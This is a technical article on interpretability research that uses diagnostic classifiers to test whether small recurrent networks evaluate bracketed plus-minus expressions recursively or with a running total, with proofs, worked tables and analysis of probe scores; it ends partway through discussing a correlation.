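# Cumulative and recursive strategies in recurrent networks that evaluate nested arithmetic

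## The arithmetic task, the networks and diagnostic classifiers

A bracketed expression such as ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) can be evaluated correctly from left to right, one symbol at a time, with either a recursive or a cumulative strategy. The recursive strategy computes a separate value for each bracket and combines it with the rest of the expression only when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, depending on the earlier operators and brackets. Between 2016 and 2020, Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, three researchers at the University of Amsterdam, investigated which strategy, if either, small recurrent neural networks had learned when trained on examples to evaluate such expressions. These networks process a sequence item by item and carry a vector of numbers forward from each item to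 the next.

The research was motivated by language, where the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they combine, and phrases sit inside other phrases. Symbolic grammars describe this nesting well, but it was unclear whether a network of numerical units with no explicit rules could handle it too. Theory had not settled the question. Even the simplest recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but the proofs assume unrealistic numerical precision, and training may never find a solution that exists in theory. The success of neural networks at translation had not settled it either, because a good translation does not reveal what information about sentence structure the network used.

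### Publication history

Veldhoen introduced the arithmetic task in a 2015 master's thesis, which also analysed a different kind of network, the recursive neural network or TreeRNN. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, a paper for a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona, first proposed diagnostic classifiers and applied them to a recurrent network. They then called the cumulative strategy the "incremental strategy". An extended version by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2018, and Hupkes and Zuidema (2018) condensed it for a conference under the same title. Hupkes (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models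 of language processing*, retold the study, added another type of network and refined the account of the cumulative strategy. Several of the central figures are the same in the workshop paper and the dissertation, so the publications report one line of experiments, extended over time, rather than a series of independent replications.

### The arithmetic language

The language has 25 words: 21 numerals for the whole numbers from -10 to 10, the operators plus and minus, and the left and right brackets. A negative number such as -3 is a single word. A numeral is an expression on its own, and every longer expression consists of two expressions joined by an operator and enclosed in brackets. Each set of expressions is named after the number of numerals in each of its expressions.

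```
L1 = { -10, -9, ..., 9, 10 }
Lk = { ( a op b ) : a in Lm, b in Ln, op is + or -, m + n = k }
```

Lk contains every expression with exactly k numerals, so ( 5 + 3 ) is in L2. Each operator has its own pair of brackets, so no convention about which operator goes first is needed. An expression with k numerals has k - 1 operators and k - 1 pairs of brackets, which makes 4k - 3 symbols in all, or 33 in L9. The number of possible bracketings grows much faster than the length, from two for three numerals to 14 for five and 1,430 for nine.

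The networks process two extreme shapes of expression very differently, so each shape has a name. A left-branching expression nests only on the left, as in ( ( ( a - b ) - c ) - d ). All its opening brackets come at the start, and each bracket closes right after its second operand. A right-branching expression nests only on the right, as in ( a - ( b - ( c - d ) ) ), and all its brackets close together at the end. L9L and L9R are the sets of left-branching and right-branching expressions with nine numerals.

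Brackets matter in this task because the expressions include subtraction. If plus were the only operator, a network could ignore every bracket and still be right. Hupkes's dissertation lists ( ( 2 - -3 ) - 6 ) and ( 2 - ( -3 - 6 ) ) among its examples of L3. They contain the same numerals and operators in the same order, but the first equals -1 and the second equals 11. Veldhoen and colleagues attribute this to subtraction being non-commutative, though strictly the reason is that subtraction is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the result.

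Hupkes argues that a network's results on natural language are hard to interpret. A network may succeed by a heuristic that has little to do with sentence structure, and a failure may reflect only one network and one body of text. In the arithmetic language, the structure and meaning of every expression and each of its parts are known exactly, and there is no ambiguity, irregular inflection or idiom. The main advantage is that someone who wants to know how a network gets its answer can write down a candidate procedure in full and work out what it would have in memory after each symbol. However, a finding about nested sums may not carry over to sentences, where meaning is not a number and structure is often uncertain.

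### Simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs

A recurrent network first converts each word into a vector, its embedding. In these experiments an embedding is two numbers, which start at random and change during training. The network then combines the current word's embedding with its hidden state, the vector of activations left over from the previous word, to produce a new hidden state. Here the hidden state has 15 numbers, one for each unit. When the network reaches the end of an expression, anything it retains about the beginning has to be in those 15 numbers (and, for one of the types below, in 15 more).

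The oldest of the three types is the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. Writing x_t for the embedding of the word at step t and h_t for the hidden state after it, the whole computation is one line:

```
h_t = tanh( W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b )
```

W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squashes each number into the range between -1 and 1. Every step rewrites the entire hidden state, so a value from ten symbols ago remains only if the weights in U preserve it through ten updates, each of which applies tanh. Such weights are hard to learn because the error signal used to adjust them fades as it travels back through the steps. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

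The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, eases the problem with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes. In the notation of Hupkes and colleagues the equations are:

```
r_t  = σ( W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r )
z_t  = σ( W_z x_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z )
h̃_t  = tanh( W x_t + U_h ( r_t ⊙ h_(t-1) ) + b_h )
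h_t  = z_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + ( 1 - z_t ) ⊙ h̃_t
```

The logistic function σ keeps the gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The network first computes the reset gate r and the update gate z from the current word and the old hidden state. It then forms a candidate state h̃, in which the reset gate sets how much the old state counts. At r = 0 the candidate depends only on the current word. The last line computes the new state as a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, with z as the weight on the old state. For example, if a unit's old value is 0.5, its candidate value is -1 and its update gate is 0.9, its new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.35. With the update gate at 1, the value would stay at 0.5, so a GRU can keep a value unchanged across a run of brackets. This definition of z matches the journal version. The workshop paper and the dissertation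 define z as the weight on the candidate, so in those two a high update gate means that the old value is mostly replaced.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU (Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997) and somewhat more complex. It carries two vectors forward, a hidden state h and a memory cell c:

```
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh( c_t )
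```

In an LSTM, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate memory c̃ is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. An LSTM can set the first two proportions separately, whereas a GRU sets both with a single gate, so keeping more of the old state always means adding less of the new one.

All of these networks are very small. With embeddings of size 2 and 15 hidden units, the recurrent layer has 270 trainable parameters in a simple recurrent network, 810 in a GRU and 1,080 in an LSTM, as calculated from their equations.

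### Training and accuracy by length

After the last symbol of an expression, a linear output unit computed one number from the final hidden state, as a weighted sum of its 15 activations plus a constant. Training adjusted all the weights and embeddings to reduce the squared difference between this number and the expression's true value. The networks received brackets as ordinary words and were given no instruction about how to handle them or about partial results. The only indirect help came from very short training expressions, which supplied the values of small brackets on their own.

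The training set held 3,000 randomly sampled expressions from each of L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7. L1 has only 21 members and L2 only 882, so those two samples must contain repeats, and testing on these sets does not measure performance on unseen expressions. For the longer sets, the test expressions were new. Hupkes and colleagues deliberately left L3, L6, L8 and L9 out of training. L3 and L6 fall between the trained lengths, while L8 and L9 are longer than any of them. The networks were trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights step by step, using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 24 expressions. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, and the dissertation adds 20 LSTMs. Each network had its own random starting weights and its own sample of training expressions.

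The simple recurrent networks did badly. Three of the 20 had a high error even on L3, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded that these had learned nothing about structure. The other 17 did better, but according to Hupkes even the best of them had an error well above the gated networks' average. How much those 17 had learned about brackets is unclear. The conference abstract by Hupkes and Zuidema concludes that simple recurrent networks "cannot" find a generalising solution, but the experiment shows only that 20 small networks failed under one training regime. Larger networks or longer training might succeed.

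Most GRUs generalised convincingly, and so did the LSTMs. Their error rose slowly with the number of numerals, and in the dissertation's results it did not jump at the lengths missing from the training set. A network that had only memorised patterns for the trained lengths should have done poorly at L3 and L6, and far worse at L8 and L9.

Some of the slow rise in error is expected, because the answers to longer expressions are more spread out. If the numerals are drawn evenly from -10 to 10, the typical size of the answer grows about threefold between L1 and L9. On the same assumption, a network that always answered zero would have a mean squared error of about 37 on L1 and about 330 on L9. Veldhoen and colleagues plotted the errors of their best networks, up to L9, on an axis whose highest mark is 20. The better networks were therefore computing approximately the right value. Their errors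 depended strongly on the direction of branching. Much of the later analysis covers only the GRU with the lowest error.

Unlike a GRU, a TreeRNN is given the bracket structure and applies the same small network to each bracket in turn, starting with the innermost. Hupkes and colleagues trained eight TreeRNNs to judge whether one expression was smaller than, equal to or larger than another. Six reached 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the other two stayed at chance. Because the order of a TreeRNN's computation is fixed in advance, researchers only need to find out how the weights carry it out, whereas with a GRU they also need to find out what the network computes at each step.

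### Diagnostic classifiers

Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had plotted the activations of single units in a network trained on text, and found units that tracked whether the current character was inside quotation marks. Hupkes and colleagues made similar plots for their best GRU on three expressions. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the sign to be applied to the next numeral switched from plus to minus, although the twelfth had almost no weight in the output. The tenth looked as if it might mark the part of an expression inside a bracket preceded by a minus sign. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs, among other things.

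The plots of individual units gave good clues, but it was hard to draw a conclusion from them. Nobody can inspect such plots for thousands of expressions, and judging by eye that two curves are similar does not give a measure of how closely they match. More seriously, a plot of one unit can only show what that unit encodes alone. If a quantity is spread over six units, or one unit encodes two quantities at once, the plots may show nothing recognisable.

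A diagnostic classifier, which other authors call a probe, replaces the eye with a fitted model. The researcher starts from a variable that the network might be computing and works out the value it should have after each symbol. That list of values is the target sequence. If the hypothesis is that the network keeps a running total, the target sequence for ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ) is 0, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, one value for each of the nine symbols. Next, the researcher freezes the weights of the trained network, runs many expressions through it and records the hidden state after every symbol. The final step is to fit a simple model that predicts the target from the hidden state at the same moment:

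```
predicted value at step t = w · h_t + c
```

Here w is a list of 15 weights and c is a constant. The fit changes only these 16 numbers and not the network, so it cannot move the hidden states towards the hypothesis. For a numerical variable such as the running total, the score is the mean squared error, or the correlation between the predicted and target values over the course of an expression. The word "classifier" is loose here, since predicting a number is regression. For a variable with two values, such as whether the next numeral should be added or subtracted, the score is the share of correct predictions.

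A high score indicates that the hidden state contains the information, wherever it sits in the 15 units. Hupkes and colleagues took it as a sign that the network computes the variable, though later work on probes has cast some doubt on that inference. They noted that the method resembles others of the time, including the one Yossi Adi and colleagues used to find out what sentence embeddings encode, and they extended it to whole procedures. Two strategies that end with the same answer can hold different values in memory along the way. After the 3 in ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), for example, the value inside the current bracket is -1, while the running total is 6. Researchers can fit a separate classifier to each strategy's sequence of values, using the same hidden states, and compare the scores.

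The classifier was deliberately linear, for two reasons. First, a powerful classifier could compute the running total from traces of the input left in the hidden state, so its success might reflect its own computation rather than the network's. A linear classifier is far less able to do this because it only takes a weighted sum. Second, the network's output unit is also linear, so a weighted sum ought to recover any quantity that feeds directly into the answer. This second reason does not apply to the gates, whose values affect the output only after a multiplication and a further non-linear step. Hupkes and colleagues thought that gates might need a more complex classifier, but warned that such a classifier could detect features the network never uses.

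## The recursive and cumulative strategies, step by step

Without errors, the two strategies give the same answers, so only a network's hidden states or the kind of mistakes it makes could indicate which one it had learned. Both strategies keep a number called the result, which holds the outcome so far, and a sign called the mode, which determines whether to add or subtract the next value. They differ in what the result represents and in what must be stored when a bracket opens.

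### The recursive strategy

A person with pencil and paper would probably evaluate ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) from the inside out: 2 - 3 is -1, adding 7 gives 6, and 5 - 6 is -1. A left-to-right procedure meets the 5 and the first minus sign before any of this, so it has to put them aside, deal with the inner brackets and come back. The recursive strategy uses two stacks for the purpose. A stack is a memory from which the item stored last comes out first, which suits brackets because the bracket that opened last also closes first. The result stack holds the unfinished values of the outer brackets, and the mode stack holds the signs for combining the inner values with them. The journal version by Hupkes and colleagues gives a procedure equivalent to this one:

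```
start     result = 0, mode = +, both stacks empty
(         push result and mode onto their stacks,
          then set result = 0 and mode = +
numeral   add it to result if mode is +, subtract it if mode is -
+         set mode = +
-         set mode = -
)         pop the mode and the outer result, then set
          result = outer result + result   if mode is +
          result = outer result - result   if mode is -
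```

Here the result is the value so far inside the current bracket. To see why the procedure is correct, suppose that the result is r and the mode is minus when the procedure reaches a part of the expression with value v. After that part, the result should be r - v, and the mode and both stacks should be as they were before. For a single numeral, this is immediate. For a bracket ( a - b ), the procedure stores r and the minus sign and starts again from 0 in plus mode. The left operand brings the result to a, the operator sets the mode to minus, and the right operand brings the result to a - b. At the closing bracket, the procedure retrieves r and the stored minus sign and computes r - ( a - b ). The same argument covers the other combinations of signs, and it holds at any depth because a and b can themselves be brackets.

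The argument depends on starting each bracket in plus mode, but the listing that Veldhoen and colleagues printed in 2016 omits this step. An opening bracket there sets the result to 0 and leaves the mode unchanged, so a minus sign in front of a bracket also applies to the first numeral inside it. For ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ), the printed procedure enters the inner bracket in minus mode, gets -2 + 3 = 1 and ends with 5 - 1 = 4 instead of 0. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), it ends with -7 instead of -1. The journal version adds the missing step. If the code that generated the target sequences had contained the same error, the diagnostic classifier for the recursive strategy would have been fitted to wrong values. Both papers report the same correlations for the two strategies, so the correction evidently did not come with new results. The worked example in the journal version has the correct values.

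Hupkes and colleagues call the recursive strategy "perhaps the most obvious candidate", and there are good reasons to expect a network to use it. The strategy mirrors how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. The bracket ( 2 - 3 ) has the value -1 wherever it appears, and the strategy computes that value the same way each time. A network could learn the routine on the two-numeral training expressions and reuse it inside longer ones. This reuse would also explain how a network handles lengths absent from its training data.

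The strategy would also work just as well if the language contained multiplication or any other operation on two numbers, because at each closing bracket it needs only the values of the two operands and the operator between them.

TreeRNNs provide some evidence that training can find the combining step. A TreeRNN computes a vector for each bracket from the vectors of its three parts:

```
p = tanh( W [ left ; operator ; right ] + b )
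```

Every vector in these experiments had two numbers. The function's output is the same size as its inputs, so it can serve as an operand in the next bracket up. Hupkes and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that they map left and right operands onto nearly perpendicular directions, and that plus and minus shift the sum towards different axes. The vectors of whole brackets lie along the same directions as the vectors of single numerals, so the function can in principle keep combining its own outputs indefinitely. The TreeRNN had learned a close approximation of recursive evaluation. But a program outside the TreeRNN builds the tree and keeps each finished vector until the other operand is ready, whereas a recurrent network has to store these intermediate results in its own hidden state.

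The recursive strategy requires a lot of storage. In a right-branching expression with nine numerals, the result stack holds the first seven when the ninth arrives, and the eighth is the current subtotal. Those eight numerals can take about 38 billion combinations of values, and a network that follows the strategy exactly has to represent each combination differently in 15 activations.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies how much memory recurrent networks need for tree-shaped problems in general, such as evaluating a nested logical formula. Its recurrent solution also keeps intermediate answers on a stack. The paper proves that, for a balanced tree with n nodes, a hidden dimension that grows with the logarithm of n is enough if the input comes in a good order, but a bad order forces any recurrent network to have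 a hidden state whose size in bits grows in proportion to n.

A good processing order starts with the branch that needs more memory. In a right-branching expression that is the innermost bracket, and by the measure of Yehudai and colleagues, a stack of size one would then be enough for an expression of any length. But the arithmetic task presents the outer numerals first, so the recursive strategy has to store one result for every open bracket. Nested sums do not need a stack of numbers, and the lower bounds of Yehudai and colleagues do not show otherwise, because they concern problems in which each node selects one of the answers below it.

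### Why one total is enough

Subtracting a bracket is the same as subtracting its first operand and then reversing the operator inside: a - ( b - c ) equals a - b + c. Repeating this step removes all the brackets and leaves a plain sum in which each numeral has a plus or minus sign. There is a simple rule for the sign. Count the minus operators that have the numeral somewhere in their right operand. If the count is even, the numeral counts positively, and if it is odd, negatively. For an expression with numerals n_1 to n_k:

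```
value = s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2 + ... + s_k n_k

s_i = (-1)^(m_i)
m_i = number of minus operators with n_i in their right operand
```

The proof builds up from small expressions to large ones. A single numeral has no operators, so its count is 0 and its sign is plus, which is correct. For a bracket ( a op b ), suppose the rule already holds for a and for b. The numerals in a are to the left of the new operator, so neither their counts nor their contributions to the value change. If the operator is plus, the same is true of the numerals in b. If it is minus, the count of each numeral in b increases by one, which reverses the sign the rule gives it, and subtracting b also reverses its contribution to the value. The rule therefore holds for the whole bracket.

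In ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the right operand of the first minus contains 2, 3 and 7, and the right operand of the second contains only 3. So 5, 2, 3 and 7 have counts of 0, 1, 2 and 1. Adding the numbers with even counts and subtracting those with odd counts gives 5 - 2 + 3 - 7 = -1.

Similar identities hold for other operations that are not associative. Lehtonen and Waldhauser (2023), in *Associativity conditions for linear quasigroups and equivalence relations on binary trees*, proved by a similar induction that if an operation transforms each operand separately and then adds the results, the value of a bracketed expression is the sum of its transformed entries. They require the transformations to be reversible, and transforming a sum must give the same result as adding the transformed terms. Each entry is transformed once for every step on the path from the whole expression down to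 it. Subtraction leaves the left operand unchanged and negates the right one, so only steps to the right affect an entry's sign, and two negations cancel.

Different bracketings can therefore be equivalent. Lehtonen and Waldhauser give the example of ( a - ( b - c ) ) - d and a - ( b - ( c - d ) ), which both equal a - b + c - d. One minus to the left of d applies to it in the first expression, and three do in the second. Both numbers are odd, so d is subtracted in both expressions.

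Csákány and Waldhauser (2011), in *Associative spectra of binary operations*, counted the different results that bracketing a chain of subtractions can give. With n numbers, the first always has a plus sign and the second a minus sign, and every combination of signs occurs for the rest, which makes 2^(n-2) possibilities. The arithmetic language mixes plus and minus, so the second number can take either sign too. Nine numerals allow 1,430 bracketings and 256 sequences of operators, or 366,080 combinations, but these reduce to 256 different signed sums. A network can therefore get every answer right by recovering just enough of the bracket structure to give each numeral its sign.

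When a network reading from left to right reaches a numeral, the numeral's sign is already determined. Every operator comes before its right operand, so the network has already read all the minus signs that affect the numeral. Later symbols cannot change the numeral's contribution, because neither plus nor minus changes its left operand.

A similar approach works for some other operations, such as averaging two numbers. Csákány and Waldhauser show that each bracket around an entry halves its weight, and a left-to-right reader can find that weight by counting the open brackets. The approach fails for multiplication. In ( ( 2 - 3 ) × 7 ), the 2 contributes 14 to the answer, but the reader can't know that before reaching the 7.

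### The cumulative strategy

The cumulative strategy puts the sign identity to work. Its result is the running total, the sum of all numerals so far, each with its final sign. Its mode is the sign that the next numeral will get, taking into account all the brackets around it. The procedure is shorter than the recursive one:

```
start     result = 0, mode = +, mode stack empty
(         push mode onto the stack
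numeral   add it to result if mode is +, subtract it if mode is -
+         no change
-         reverse mode
)         pop mode from the stack
```

In the cumulative strategy, an opening bracket leaves the running total and the mode (the current sign) unchanged. That sign applies to the whole bracket, so the left operand takes it too. A plus between the operands gives the right operand the same sign, and a minus gives it the opposite sign. At the closing bracket, the procedure restores the sign it had on entry, because a minus inside the bracket doesn't affect anything outside it. By the end of any part of the expression, the procedure has added that part's value to the running total or subtracted it, according to the sign it had when the part began.

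The cumulative strategy needs a stack for the signs but not for the running total. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate this with two expressions that differ only in their first operator, ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) and ( 8 + ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ). The symbols just before the 2 are the same in both, but the 2 has to be added in the first expression, since 8 - 5 + 7 + 2 = 12, and subtracted in the second, since 8 + 5 - 7 - 2 = 4. The strategy therefore has to store the effect of the first operator while it processes ( 5 - 7 ).

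The cumulative strategy is attractive for a small network mainly because it uses less memory. Veldhoen and colleagues describe storing only information about operators as "less demanding" than storing the outcomes of brackets as well. Both strategies put one sign on the mode stack for every open bracket, but the cumulative strategy needs no result stack. After eight numerals, its running total lies between -80 and 80, so it has 161 possible values, compared with the 38 billion combinations that the recursive strategy may have to distinguish.

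Signs are also easier than numbers to store in a network with continuous activations. A sign has only two possible values, so it may still be readable when somewhat degraded, whereas a degraded number becomes a different number. The cumulative strategy needs less arithmetic too. It takes nine additions or subtractions to evaluate an expression with nine numerals. The recursive strategy takes eight more, one at each closing bracket, although some of these only add a value to 0.

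Another argument for the running total is that training minimised squared error. If the numerals are drawn evenly from -10 to 10, those still to come contribute zero on average, whatever their signs. The running total is then the mean of all the values the expression could still have, which makes it the best guess under squared error. Hupkes and colleagues similarly describe the running total as a prediction of the solution that is available at any moment. However, training scored only the output after the last symbol, so it did not reward good guesses before that. Still, a network that keeps its best guess in a form the output unit can read needs no further computation after the last symbol.

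The cumulative strategy, by contrast, is specialised. It relies on the particular way plus and minus treat their operands, and it never computes the value of an inner bracket separately. When it handles ( 2 - 3 ) inside ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), it subtracts the 2 and adds the 3, which is the opposite of what it does when ( 2 - 3 ) stands alone. The answer is always right, but someone who expects networks to build the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts would find this odd.

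### Both strategies on one expression

The table shows both procedures applied to ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ). Each row gives the state after reading one more symbol, with the top of each stack on the right. Hupkes uses the same expression as the worked example in the dissertation.

| Symbol | Bracket subtotal | Recursive mode | Result stack | Recursive mode stack | Running total | Cumulative mode | Cumulative mode stack |
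|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | + | 0 | + | 5 | + | + |
| - | 5 | - | 0 | + | 5 | - | + |
| ( | 0 | + | 0, 5 | +, - | 5 | - | +, - |
| ( | 0 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, -, + | 5 | - | +, -, - |
| 2 | 2 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, -, + | 3 | - | +, -, - |
| - | 2 | - | 0, 5, 0 | +, -, + | 3 | + | +, -, - |
| 3 | -1 | - | 0, 5, 0 | +, -, + | 6 | + | +, -, - |
| ) | -1 | + | 0, 5 | +, - | 6 | - | +, - |
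| + | -1 | + | 0, 5 | +, - | 6 | - | +, - |
| 7 | 6 | + | 0, 5 | +, - | -1 | - | +, - |
| ) | -1 | - | 0 | + | -1 | - | + |
| ) | -1 | + | empty | empty | -1 | + | empty |

The bracket subtotal and the running total agree after the first three symbols and the last two, but differ after the eight in between, as do the two modes. Over all 13 symbols, the correlation between the two totals is about -0.08, so in this expression one is almost useless as a linear predictor of the other. A classifier that recovers one strategy's values from the hidden states therefore won't necessarily recover the other's, although the correlation varies considerably between expressions.

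The values also change at different moments. The bracket subtotal resets to 0 at an opening bracket, changes at numerals and can change again at a closing bracket, as it does here from 6 to -1 when it is subtracted from the stored 5. The running total changes only at numerals, so it reaches the final answer at the last numeral, even if brackets still have to close.

This last difference is largest in right-branching expressions. In ( 8 - ( 5 - ( 2 - 7 ) ) ), the running total reaches the correct answer, -2, at the 7 and stays there through the three closing brackets. The bracket subtotal is -5 at the 7, 10 after the first closing bracket, and -2 only after the second. In L9R, where eight closing brackets follow the last numeral, a network with the cumulative strategy would just have to preserve its answer through those brackets, while one with the recursive strategy would still have to do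 most of its combining.

The two strategies also set the mode differently. In the recursive strategy, the mode depends only on the latest operator inside the current bracket, so a plus sign always sets it to plus. In the cumulative strategy, a plus sign leaves the mode unchanged, and the mode depends on minus signs that may be much earlier in the expression. After the plus sign in the table, the recursive mode is plus and the cumulative mode is minus. Both are correct, because the recursive strategy next adds 7 to the value of the bracket, while the cumulative strategy subtracts it from the total.

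Hupkes and colleagues point out that such differences lead to different predictions about which expressions are hard under limited memory or noise. In the table's example, suppose that a network loses the minus sign it stored at the second opening bracket and later retrieves a plus instead. With the recursive strategy, the network would then compute 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 5 - 6 = -1 at the second-to-last symbol. With the cumulative strategy, the same error would not change the answer, since no numeral comes after the sign is retrieved. Only the sign stored at the third opening bracket matters there. If it is retrieved as a plus, the network adds the 7 instead of subtracting it and gets 13.

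More generally, the cumulative strategy uses a stored sign only if a numeral follows the closing bracket that retrieves it. In a right-branching expression, no numeral follows a closing bracket, so the mode stack has no effect on the answer. In a left-branching expression, the stack is essential, as Hupkes notes. After ( a - b the mode is minus, and the closing bracket has to restore plus before the next minus sign reverses it. But every sign on the stack is a plus here, so a procedure could work with less storage than the full stack.

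### Left-branching expressions cannot separate the strategies

In a left-branching expression such as ( ( ( a - b ) - c ) - d ), the bracket subtotal and the running total are equal after every symbol, whatever the numerals and operators. This follows from going through the expression in order:

1. All the opening brackets come first. The recursive strategy stores a 0 and a plus at each of them and continues with result 0 and mode plus. The cumulative strategy also stores a plus each time, and its result and mode stay at 0 and plus.
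2. The first numeral brings both results to the same value, and both modes are still plus.
3. At the next operator, the recursive strategy sets its mode to that operator. The cumulative strategy leaves its mode at plus if the operator is plus and reverses it to minus if the operator is minus. The two modes are again the same.
4. The next numeral changes both results by the same amount.
5. At the closing bracket, the recursive strategy retrieves a plus and a 0 and computes 0 + result, which changes nothing. The cumulative strategy retrieves a plus and leaves its result alone. Both modes are now plus.

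Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the expression ends, and both strategies have the same result after each symbol. In ( ( 2 - -3 ) - 6 ), for instance, the results are 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, -1, -1.

Only left-branching expressions have this property. Any other expression contains at least one bracket as a right operand. When that bracket opens, the bracket subtotal resets to 0 while the running total stays the same, so the two differ unless the running total is also 0.

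The two strategies also give identical values for all expressions in L1 and L2, because two numerals can be bracketed in only one way. So a network's success on L1, L2 or L9L is not evidence for either strategy, and neither is a classifier's success in recovering the values. If the classifiers for the two strategies score differently on these sets, the difference must come from the other expressions they were fitted on, since the targets are the same. Left-branching expressions are a small part of the language, since only one bracketing of each length is left-branching.

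### A rule that ignores brackets

A third procedure is useful for comparison, though it often gives wrong answers. It skips all brackets and gives each numeral the sign of the most recent operator, with a plus for the first numeral. Like the cumulative strategy, this bracket-ignoring rule keeps a single total that changes only at numerals. Unlike both strategies, it has no stack and stores only the last operator besides the total.

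On ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) the rule computes 5 - 2 - 3 + 7 = 7, but the correct answer is -1. Its total after each symbol is 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 7. This matches the running total for the first seven symbols and goes wrong at the 3, which should be added because two minus signs apply to it. The 2 gets the correct sign because the only minus that applies to it is the operator before it. In general, the rule gets the sign wrong on numerals after the first inside a bracket with a minus in front of it, and each wrong sign shifts the answer by twice the numeral.

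The rule is always right for expressions in which no bracket directly follows a minus sign. These include every left-branching expression, so all three procedures have the same values at every step on those. They also include many short expressions of other shapes. If every combination of bracketing and operators is equally likely, the rule gets every sign right in 75 per cent of L3 expressions, about 40 per cent of L5 and about 11 per cent of L9. These figures are calculated from the grammar, not from network performance.

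A network that ignores brackets would also keep a running total that changes with each numeral, and this total would match the correct one over the first part of many expressions. A running total alone therefore does not show that a network handles brackets. Evidence for the cumulative strategy has to come from numerals whose sign depends on an earlier minus outside their own bracket, like the 3 and the 7 in the example.

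## What the diagnostic classifiers found

The comparison between the two strategies comes from a single network, the GRU with the lowest error. Veldhoen and colleagues fitted three linear diagnostic classifiers to its hidden states, one each for the running total, the bracket subtotal and the mode. They scored the classifiers on each length from L1 to L9 and on the left-branching and right-branching sets, L9L and L9R.

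Hupkes and colleagues did not fit a classifier to the recursive strategy's own mode. They write in the conference abstract that the mode "plays no role in the recursive strategy", but this is true only of the cumulative mode. The experiment therefore compares the strategies on their totals and tests the mode only for the cumulative strategy.

### The scores

Across 5,000 expressions from L9, the correlation between predicted and target values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket subtotal. The running total also had lower squared error. The classifier for the mode was correct for 98 to 100 per cent of symbols in expressions up to L5 and 93 per cent in L9. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network was unlikely to follow a fully recursive strategy with a stack of numbers, and that its strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. They qualified the match partly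 because the cumulative classifiers did badly on right-branching expressions.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the target's variance that a linear prediction accounts for, which is about 90 per cent for the running total and 27 per cent for the bracket subtotal. The 5,000 test expressions contain 165,000 symbols, so a different sample of expressions would almost certainly have given similar figures. It is much less certain that a second GRU would have.

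With 93 per cent accuracy, the classifier gets the mode wrong at an average of slightly more than two of the 33 symbols in an L9 expression. The mode matters only immediately before each of the nine numerals. The published accuracy covers all symbols, so the accuracy at those nine points could be higher or lower.

### Squared error and the spread of the targets

Squared errors for two different targets are not directly comparable, because a target that varies less is easier to predict. If the numerals are drawn evenly from -10 to 10, the spread is easy to calculate:

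```
variance of one numeral            = (21² - 1) / 12  ≈ 36.7
variance of a total of n numerals  ≈ 36.7 n
```

Plus and minus signs don't affect the variance of a total, since a numeral and its negative have the same variance. After the last numeral of an L9 expression, the running total has a variance of about 330. The bracket subtotal includes only the numerals inside the current bracket, so it never includes more numerals than the running total and usually includes fewer. Averaged over the 33 symbols of an L9 expression, the running total contains 4.6 numerals and the bracket subtotal between 2.3 and 2.5, depending on how the bracketings are sampled. A classifier that always predicted zero would therefore have a mean squared error of about 170 for the running total and 83 to 92 for the bracket subtotal. Comparing raw squared errors strongly favors the bracket subtotal, but the running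 total still had the lower error.

The publications plot the squared errors as bars on an axis that runs to 100 but do not print the values. The correlations set a lower limit, because a prediction with correlation r cannot have a squared error below (1 - r²) times the variance of the target. For L9, this limit is about 17 for the running total and 61 to 67 for the bracket subtotal, which means a typical error of at least about 4 for the total and 8 for the subtotal. Even the running total can be read only approximately, with an error as large as a medium-sized numeral.

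This estimate assumes that the correlation was calculated over the symbols of all expressions together, not calculated for each expression and then averaged. The papers do not specify which, but their chart of correlations has a place for L1. An L1 expression has only one symbol, so it cannot have a correlation of its own, which makes pooling more likely.

### What a correlation of 0.52 means

A correlation of 0.52 looks like evidence that the network is partly recursive. But the two targets are related, and a network that stored only the running total would also get a positive score on the bracket subtotal. At every symbol:

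```
running total = signed sum of the numerals outside the current bracket
                + s × bracket subtotal
```

Here s is the sign, +1 or -1, that the cumulative strategy applies to the current bracket as a whole. After the 3 in ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the number outside the bracket is 5, s is -1 and the bracket subtotal is -1, so the result is 5 + (-1)(-1) = 6.

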